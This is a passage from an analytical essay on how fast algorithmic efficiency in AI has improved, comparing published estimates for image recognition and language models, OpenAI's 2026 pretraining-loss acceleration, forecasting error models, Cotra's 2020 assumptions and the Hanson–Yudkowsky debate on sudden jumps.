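Multiplying the two numbers assumes that the newer method's advantage is the same at every scale. In the example, the developer measured a tenfold saving at 10 units and applied it at 50. Checking that the saving holds at 50 would require training the old method with 500 units, which hardly anyone would pay for.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet competition, as their baseline. They trained it and a series of later networks from scratch, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's final accuracy. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed one forty-fourth as much computation as AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made the computation 11 times cheaper.

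Five networks set efficiency records in turn, raising the total gain to 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and finally 44 times. The first, GoogLeNet in 2014, accounts for about two of the five and a half doublings. The researchers who saw these results mostly found the gains surprisingly regular, but there were only five records, and none came between GoogLeNet's and the next one in 2017.

The 44-fold figure also depends on training details. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Changing the rate at which training adjustments shrank often raised the measured efficiency of later networks by a factor of two to four, with no real effect on their final accuracy. The count also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown argue that the advances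 that first make a capability possible could increase efficiency by a factor of 100 or more.

They found faster progress in machine translation, where the computation needed for a given quality fell 61-fold in three years. This led them to ask whether AI might have its own algorithmic Moore's law. They expected similar rates on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress. Grace had warned that such tasks would make algorithms look good.

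Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the published results of 124 ImageNet models instead of retraining the models. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its training computation, its number of training images and its year. They estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a 2.5-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

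Part of the difference from the earlier figure comes from the choice of target. AlexNet's accuracy soon became easy to reach, and an easy target makes algorithms look less important because old methods can reach it with a bit more computation, while they may need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu find a halving time of 7.7 months when progress is measured at 60 percent accuracy, but 0.67 months at 88 percent, or about 250,000-fold a year. They also attribute part of the difference to retraining old networks on modern software, which gives those networks the benefit of improvements that did not exist when they were new.

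Their equation has a single rate of progress for the whole period because they had few models from the early years, and a separate rate for each year would have been too noisy. They warn readers not to conclude that "the pace of algorithmic innovation has actually been constant".

### The equation for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies a similar method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The task is to predict the next word in standard collections of text, and the loss measures how badly a model does. In simple form, the equation is

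loss = A·e^(−p·t) ÷ N^a + B·e^(−q·t) ÷ D^b

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years since a reference date. The researchers fitted the other letters to the data. The loss falls with a bigger network, more text or a later date, where the later date stands in for better algorithms.

In this equation, one year of progress does as much as multiplying N by e^(p/a) and D by e^(q/b). Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two factors multiply. With the fitted values,

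yearly gain = e^(0.004/0.068) × e^(0.036/0.040) ≈ 1.06 × 2.46 ≈ 2.6

The paper's median estimate, from repeatedly resampling the data, is a halving every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, two- to sixfold, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

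The constant rate is an assumption of the equation, since p and q each have one value for all eleven years. If every improvement had arrived in a single month of 2017, the fit would still have produced a yearly rate. The researchers tested for a change of pace by allowing one rate before a chosen year and another after it. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but splitting the data at other years between 2016 and 2020 made little difference. They acknowledge that the test is too weak to rule out smaller changes. The data are therefore compatible with either steady or fairly uneven progress.

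Simpler comparisons give less consistent results. The computation needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but for Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, it halved every 14.9 months. Extending the fitted trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but the data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the equation treats all developers as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has studied the same question, argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. A later recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

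### Many tests on one scale

Next-word prediction is a poor guide to how well language models do what people now use them for, but most other tests become too easy within a year or two. Models from 2020 would have scored near zero on a test that can distinguish between those of 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assigns each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Because the models were scored on overlapping sets of tests, the scale can link models that have no test in common, much as chess ratings link programs from distant decades through intermediate opponents.

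They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they compared small and large models from the same family, which share a training method. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

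A small change in k greatly changes the estimated yearly gain, because k is in the exponent. Estimates from the separate Llama families range from fourfold to twentyfold a year, and their confidence intervals together span 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7-fold, but an ordinary regression gives twentyfold. Direct comparisons of similarly capable models are even less stable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

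The capability scale contains no dates, so unlike the earlier equations it can show a change of pace. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained capability almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. This finding is uncertain, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of artificial histories that had none. Capability also depends on computation, so a faster rise need not come from algorithms. Still, a forecaster who extended the straight line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, took the lead.

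### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) divided 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, into three periods. They estimated a separate level of efficiency for each period and each large developer, so they did not have to assume a constant rate. Progress common to all developers reduced the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

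*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives a similar figure from METR's time horizons. It calculates how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed increase in the horizon, subtracts the growth in actual computation, and attributes the remainder, about 3.5-fold a year, to algorithms. The assumed benefit of extra computation is based on only two model families.

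*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year in an average with subjective weights. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

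*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models rather than training them. It finds that the price of achieving a given test result fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about threefold a year to algorithms, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices and counting only open models, whose prices are less affected by changes in competition.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, combines this last estimate with three estimates for training and gets 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, which includes all stages of training, though Ho says his number might change from day to day.

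The table converts every estimate into a yearly factor. Intervals are 95 percent unless the table says otherwise.

| Source | Models from | Task | Method | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | none given |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | Translation | Comparison of two models | about 4 | none given |
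| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Image recognition | Fitted equation | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Next-word prediction | Fitted equation | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Broad knowledge test | Separate level for each period | about 3.5 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | 38 tests on one scale | Fitted equation | 6 | 1–50 |
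| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | up to 2025 | METR's time horizon | Growth left after computation | 3.5 | 2–40, as listed by Epoch AI |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Index of several tests | Lines through the most economical models | 16 (median) to 60 | none given |
| *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | Science questions | Prices for using open models | about 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
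| Epoch AI | recent models | All training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2012–2025 | Several | Pool of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Every central estimate is faster than Moore's law at its height, which was about 1.4-fold a year. But the estimates differ enough to change projections greatly. In three years, efficiency would grow 16-fold at a rate of 2.5-fold a year, and 1,000-fold at a rate of tenfold a year.

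### Why the estimates differ

The choice of models may affect the estimate most. Mertens and colleagues' data give three figures for the same test over much the same period. The average gain common to all developers was 7.5-fold. But the smallest model from a major developer to pass a fairly low score needed one-fiftieth of the computation of the first model to pass it, and with minor developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, a model near the top of the range used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A line through the models that used the least computation therefore partly measures how exceptional those models are. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also leaves out proprietary models without good estimates of training computation, though its author expects this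 to make the result too low.

Most of these estimates count better training data as better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar, and suspects that much of the gain comes from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily and add text written by other models.

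In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. The usual accounting leaves out the computation used for the teacher. Distillation also fits poorly with the idea of effective compute, because it lets a developer catch up to existing models with little computation but doesn't help them surpass the best one on the same budget.

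The language-model equation attributes nearly all progress to more efficient use of data, which is consistent with Ho's suspicion. But he calls this weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure can result in most of the progress being attributed to more efficient use of parameters instead.

Different capabilities have also improved at different rates. On a hard mathematics test, Mertens and colleagues found a common gain of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The older language-model estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes improvements in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. None of the newer estimates fully covers post-training, because developers publish too little about how much computation it uses.

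Some of the measured gain could come from developers training their models for particular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests whose results developers publicise with tests whose results they do not. Models appeared slightly more capable on the publicised tests, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Efficiency in training and efficiency in use can also diverge. A developer may train a small model for longer than necessary because it will be cheap to run for millions of users. In the few comparisons Hernandez and Brown made for image recognition, the two improved at about the same pace. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives halving times of 8 months for pretraining, 6 months according to a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months for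 use. These figures are close, but they describe different things, so they do not confirm one another as three measurements of the same rate would.

Most of these methods also assume that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of computation at every scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it is wrong for some of the most important algorithmic improvements.

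## Neural networks: a few large steps, and a faster pace in 2026

The estimates of yearly gains do not show which inventions produced those gains. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by replacing parts of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

The modern model was a Transformer. The tested parts were:

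- the activation function, a formula the network applies to the numbers passing through it
- the position encoding, which represents the order of the words
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments at each stage of training
- the optimiser, the rule for making those adjustments

Most were worth less than twofold. Normalisation and the optimiser helped most, and the common learning-rate schedules were almost equally good.

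The comparison started from the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer can use every earlier word directly. With a tiny amount of training, about 10¹⁵ operations, all the tested changes together made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, but the improvements partly overlapped, unlike the techniques in optimisation solvers, which often make each other more effective.

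Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for three things they had not tested: a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), about threefold from better data, and about 1.6-fold from better ways of cutting text into pieces. This brought the total to 76-fold. They compare this with a figure about 290 times larger, the 22,000-fold gain over about ten years that they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

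### Gains that grow with scale

To look for the missing gains, they trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They included an early-style Transformer without four of the later improvements. For each design they fitted the equation

loss − 1.9 = A ÷ C^a

where C is the training computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent a shows how quickly the rest of the loss falls as computation grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

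With these exponents, reducing the avoidable loss by a tenth takes 4.8 times as much computation for an LSTM but only 3.1 times as much for a modern Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grows as the loss decreases. In the experiments, it grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at 4.4. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made after 2017 save about the same fraction of computation at every scale.

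The experiments measure this difference but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that even a large LSTM has to compress everything it has processed into a single memory, so extra capacity helps it less.

The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing computation differently between network size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the network. Under their rule, a thousandfold increase meant a network about 155 times as large but only 6.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 32 times each for the same increase. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments.

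Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using Hoffmann's equation for the loss, rather than testing it experimentally. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ operations, a 3.4-fold gain at 10²² and about an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴. A mistaken rule can therefore waste most of the computation in a large training run, though it does little harm in a small one.

The table shows their estimate for 2023, when they put a typical budget for a notable model at 1.3 × 10²² operations. It gives each share in doublings so that the shares add up.

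| Change since the LSTM | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing network size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from better algorithms is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. A university group with a small budget has therefore gained far less than a large company has.

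Since two changes account for 88 percent of the total, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with rare design changes between long periods of small refinements. These advances are about as irregular in timing and size as those in many classical algorithm families.

### How one step can look like steady progress

Measured efficiency can nevertheless rise smoothly for years after a single step, as with Shamos's algorithm on lists that keep growing. Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to early Transformers in 2017 and never improved their methods again, while training budgets kept growing at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold for a 2017 budget. From the two exponents,

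yearly growth of the advantage = 4.1^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 1.59

or 59 percent a year.

| Year | Training budget (2017 = 1) | Efficiency compared with an LSTM | Efficiency compared with the 2017 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| 2019 | 17 | 194 | 1 |
| 2021 | 280 | 490 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4,750 | 1,240 | 1 |

A researcher would report six years of steady exponential progress with the LSTM as the baseline, but none with the 2017 Transformer. The trend measured from the LSTM would also stop as soon as budgets stopped growing.

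How much this distorts an estimate depends on how old its baseline is. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is probably small inside AI companies, because he guesses that they compare each new method with a recent one. In his invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company tested the new method at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, it might find a 2.5-fold gain. Companies have not published such comparisons, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

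The baseline also matters for the yearly estimates from recent models. Mertens and colleagues found a common gain of about 3.5-fold a year among models released from late 2022 onwards. Developers had abandoned LSTMs for this work long before then, so the switch to Transformers cannot explain the gain. Much of it must come from better data, later training stages or improvements that nobody has isolated.

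### How far the experiments can be extended

The 3,360-fold total depends on extending the fitted curves from experiments of at most roughly 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 compute budget, which is about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, and the total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so the conclusion that gains are concentrated is more reliable than the total itself.

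The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that one layer worked better than two in their LSTM, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. A 2025 study found that, with the right settings, there was only a very small difference for Transformers between Adam and an older optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, which researchers had long thought was much worse.

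Data may be the most important omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because losses are hard to compare when the training texts differ. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The earliest collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later ones drew on much more of the web, with trained classifiers picking out useful pages.

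Patel and Han's experiment would have missed both large steps, because the period it covers begins after the switch to Transformers and rebalancing brings almost no gain at 10¹⁹ operations. But it suggests that Gundlach and colleagues undercount the progress from better training data, which came through many separate changes. Adding a 12-fold data gain to the 3,360-fold total would lower the share of the two large steps from 88 percent to about two-thirds, though this adjustment is rough because the periods and measures differ. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text.

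They add that efficiency may be the wrong measure for much design research. Many improvements keep training from failing as networks grow, or make it practical on thousands of chips. Such an improvement may save few operations in a small test but still make the next tenfold increase in budget possible.

The experiments also include no innovations from after 2023 and cover only pretraining. They leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from this stage.

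### OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2026

Newer evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining alone. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure when setting common safety limits. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

The measure, log-perplexity, is the same quantity as the loss in the earlier experiments. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it in advance, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce major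 results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the scores against release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. It leaves out a model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier line in February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November, while the new line gives about 0.12.

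Progress was uneven within the slow period. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is slightly more than the total fall the first line gives from late 2022 to February 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, despite being released nearly three years apart. If the first line began at GPT-4, its slope would be much closer to zero and the ratio would be far higher than seven. The ratio is therefore less certain than the change of pace, because it depends heavily on where the line starts.

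Some of the change could come from the measurement. According to the same blog post, OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen code for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so scores before and after the change are not comparable without a correction, and it is unclear whether OpenAI made one. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a fall that began two years later. Newer models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which would improve their scores on this test more than their general ability.

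AI models can become more capable without a lower pretraining loss, so a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not mean that AI as a whole improved seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but o3 scored 149 on a capability scale and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) examines reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed, so progress in another stage of training made up for the lack of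 progress in pretraining.

Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It also shows loss falling over time, but Kaplan warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

### What could have caused the faster fall

A single breakthrough would normally cause one drop in loss, which would then keep falling at its old pace. The loss of OpenAI's models fell across several releases, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and the unreleased model's was lower still. One discovery could cause this pattern only if its benefit grew with scale, as the Transformer's did, or if OpenAI introduced it in stages.

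More computation must be part of the explanation. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did later. But a standard scaling law predicts that loss falls more and more slowly when computation grows at a constant rate, because each further reduction needs a larger increase in computation. A faster fall requires faster growth in computation, better methods, or both.

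The loss alone does not show how much effective compute grew. As a rough illustration, using the modern Transformer's exponent of 0.093, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would require about 7 times as much effective compute if a perfect model could reach zero. It would require about 130 times as much if the unavoidable loss on this code is 0.5, and about 1,200 times if it is 0.6. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which value is closest, and an exponent from tiny models trained on web text may not apply to large models and code.

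A backlog of ordinary work may be enough to explain the change. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) criticises METR's analysis for omitting this possibility. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied many accumulated improvements, and then trained larger models in quick succession on chips it already had.

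The numbers are at least compatible with that. Over two years, budget growth of 4.1-fold a year and efficiency gains of threefold a year multiply effective compute about 150-fold. This would explain the fall in loss if the unavoidable part of the loss is 0.5 or lower, but not if it is 0.6. The solver CPLEX made a similar jump in 1998, when its developers put thirty years of published ideas into one release. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5, so the recent pace is roughly three times the long-run average.

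AI systems that help with research could also have contributed, and the best evidence for this comes from another company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, but with only moderate confidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

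A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) on LessWrong proposes a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to gain capability about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI systems were then too weak to have done much of the research. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Both accelerations would then come from another single change of method.

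Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has contributed and takes the doubling as evidence that a shortage of computation does not yet prevent extra research effort from helping. He still thinks it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later, particularly if important methods are better only at larger scales.

These explanations predict different things for 2027. If the cause is a backlog of ideas and chips, loss should return to a slower decline once OpenAI has used them up. If AI research is the main cause, the pace should hold or increase as the systems improve. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities sooner by publishing how much computation it used to train each model. Raschka asks for the same chart with computation in place of dates, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from more computation and how much from better methods.

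## Forecasting when progress may jump

The simplest way to forecast progress is to extend the average yearly gain. A forecast made this way in February 2026 would have missed most of the subsequent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Researchers have tested how often such forecasts fail, using technologies with much longer records than language models.

### Testing trends on the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, none of which was an algorithm. They then made more than 6,000 forecasts, each using only data up to some past date to predict a technology's cost up to 20 years later, and compared them with the actual costs.

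They treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + average change + random shock

If costs followed a fixed trend line, a bad year would be a temporary departure and the cost would return to the line. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster takes the average change over the past m years and extends it for τ years from today's cost. The expected squared error of the forecast is

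K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ comes from the accumulating shocks, and τ²/m from the fact that a few years of data give only a rough average. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is 3.7 times K with 33 years of data and 7.7 times K with five.

Real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but Farmer and Lafond had to adjust it because good years tended to follow good years. Without that adjustment, the predicted squared errors were only about half the real ones. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year, the method gave a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

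*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on cumulative production, a rough proxy for effort, with forecasts based on time. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction. Counting research effort may therefore add little to an algorithm forecast until effort stops growing at its usual pace.

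In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more. Extrapolating their fitted relationship slightly beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest improver, gives a volatility (K) of about 0.86 for a technology that improves threefold a year. A three-year forecast based on ten years of data would be a 27-fold gain with a typical error of a factor of 7, so anything from 4-fold to 180-fold would be unsurprising. Language models may be steadier than this, but we can't tell from estimates that assume a constant rate.

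The method breaks down for a single algorithm family. In the earlier example of one millionfold advance in fifty years, the formula gives a 16-fold gain over the next ten, with a typical error of a factor of 1,000. If advances come at random, once in fifty years on average, the true outcome is either no gain (82 percent) or at least a millionfold gain (18 percent), so a 16-fold gain cannot happen. A forecaster who used only the last twenty years, which had no advances, would do even worse, because the average change and the shocks would both be zero and the formula would predict no progress with complete certainty.

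Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of such extreme changes in their cost data. Their error bands are probably a fair guide to totals that combine many advances, but not to progress on any one problem.

### Searching for sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for the sudden jumps that a random walk with modest shocks leaves out. The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly gained 200, the jump represented 100 years of progress at the old rate.

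Researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a hundred years' worth of progress at once. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable brought about 2,000 years' worth in message speed. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the frequency they found is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Even in these trends, large and clear jumps made up only 14 percent of total progress in the average trend.

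Jumps were much more common in measures of a single product feature than in measures of how well the product did its job. Of 16 single-feature trends, such as the size of the largest ship, 11 had at least one jump of a century or more of progress, counting the less clear cases. None of the six performance trends did. Algorithms seem to follow a similar pattern. The exponent for matrix multiplication, a single feature, has moved in jumps, while the speed of commercial solvers, which depends on many techniques, has improved more evenly.

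AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, nor in image recognition when AlexNet won in 2012. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the earlier trend covered only two years. The threshold is also very high for a fast-moving field, since ten years of progress at threefold a year is a 59,000-fold gain. AlphaGo's lead of about four years over other Go programs would have fallen below it. An advance too small to count in this search can therefore still make a three-year forecast badly wrong.

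### What Cotra assumed in 2020

Forecasters of advanced AI have had less data to work with than either of these studies used. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She used the human brain and evolution to guess how much computation this would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how fast hardware would become cheaper, how much developers would spend, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the computation needed.

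Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Grace's 2013 survey and on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the training compute needed for a given level of image recognition performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years and a limit on the total gain, partly because people working on a benchmark can test each idea directly, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative system to find out what helped. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast.

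Later measurements for language models are mostly much higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. It also quotes separate rates from Gundlach and colleagues for small and large training runs. The table shows what each rate would give over seven years.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Factor per year | Gain over seven years |
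|---|---|---|
| Cotra, halving every three years | 1.26 | 5 |
| Cotra, halving every two years | 1.41 | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5 | 17 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 | 38 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.5 | 610 |
| Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | 700 |

By the GPT-2 measure, Cotra's assumption was too low by a factor of roughly 60 to 140. Her adjustment made the estimate less accurate, though the unadjusted figure would also have been far too low. But GPT-2's loss is now easy to reach, and nobody knows whether the computation needed for a transformative system has fallen as quickly.

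If training budgets grow about fourfold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold error shifts a forecast date by only about two years. The shift would be much larger if spending levelled off and most of the growth had to come from algorithms.

### A few large insights or many small ones

A smooth rate like Cotra's leaves out large jumps, which were central to Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias about the future of AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute where Grace later wrote her survey.

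Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most. His main analogy was human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to enormously greater abilities. An AI system that could improve its own design would also use each gain to find the next. A single project might then go from unremarkable to far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone could copy it.

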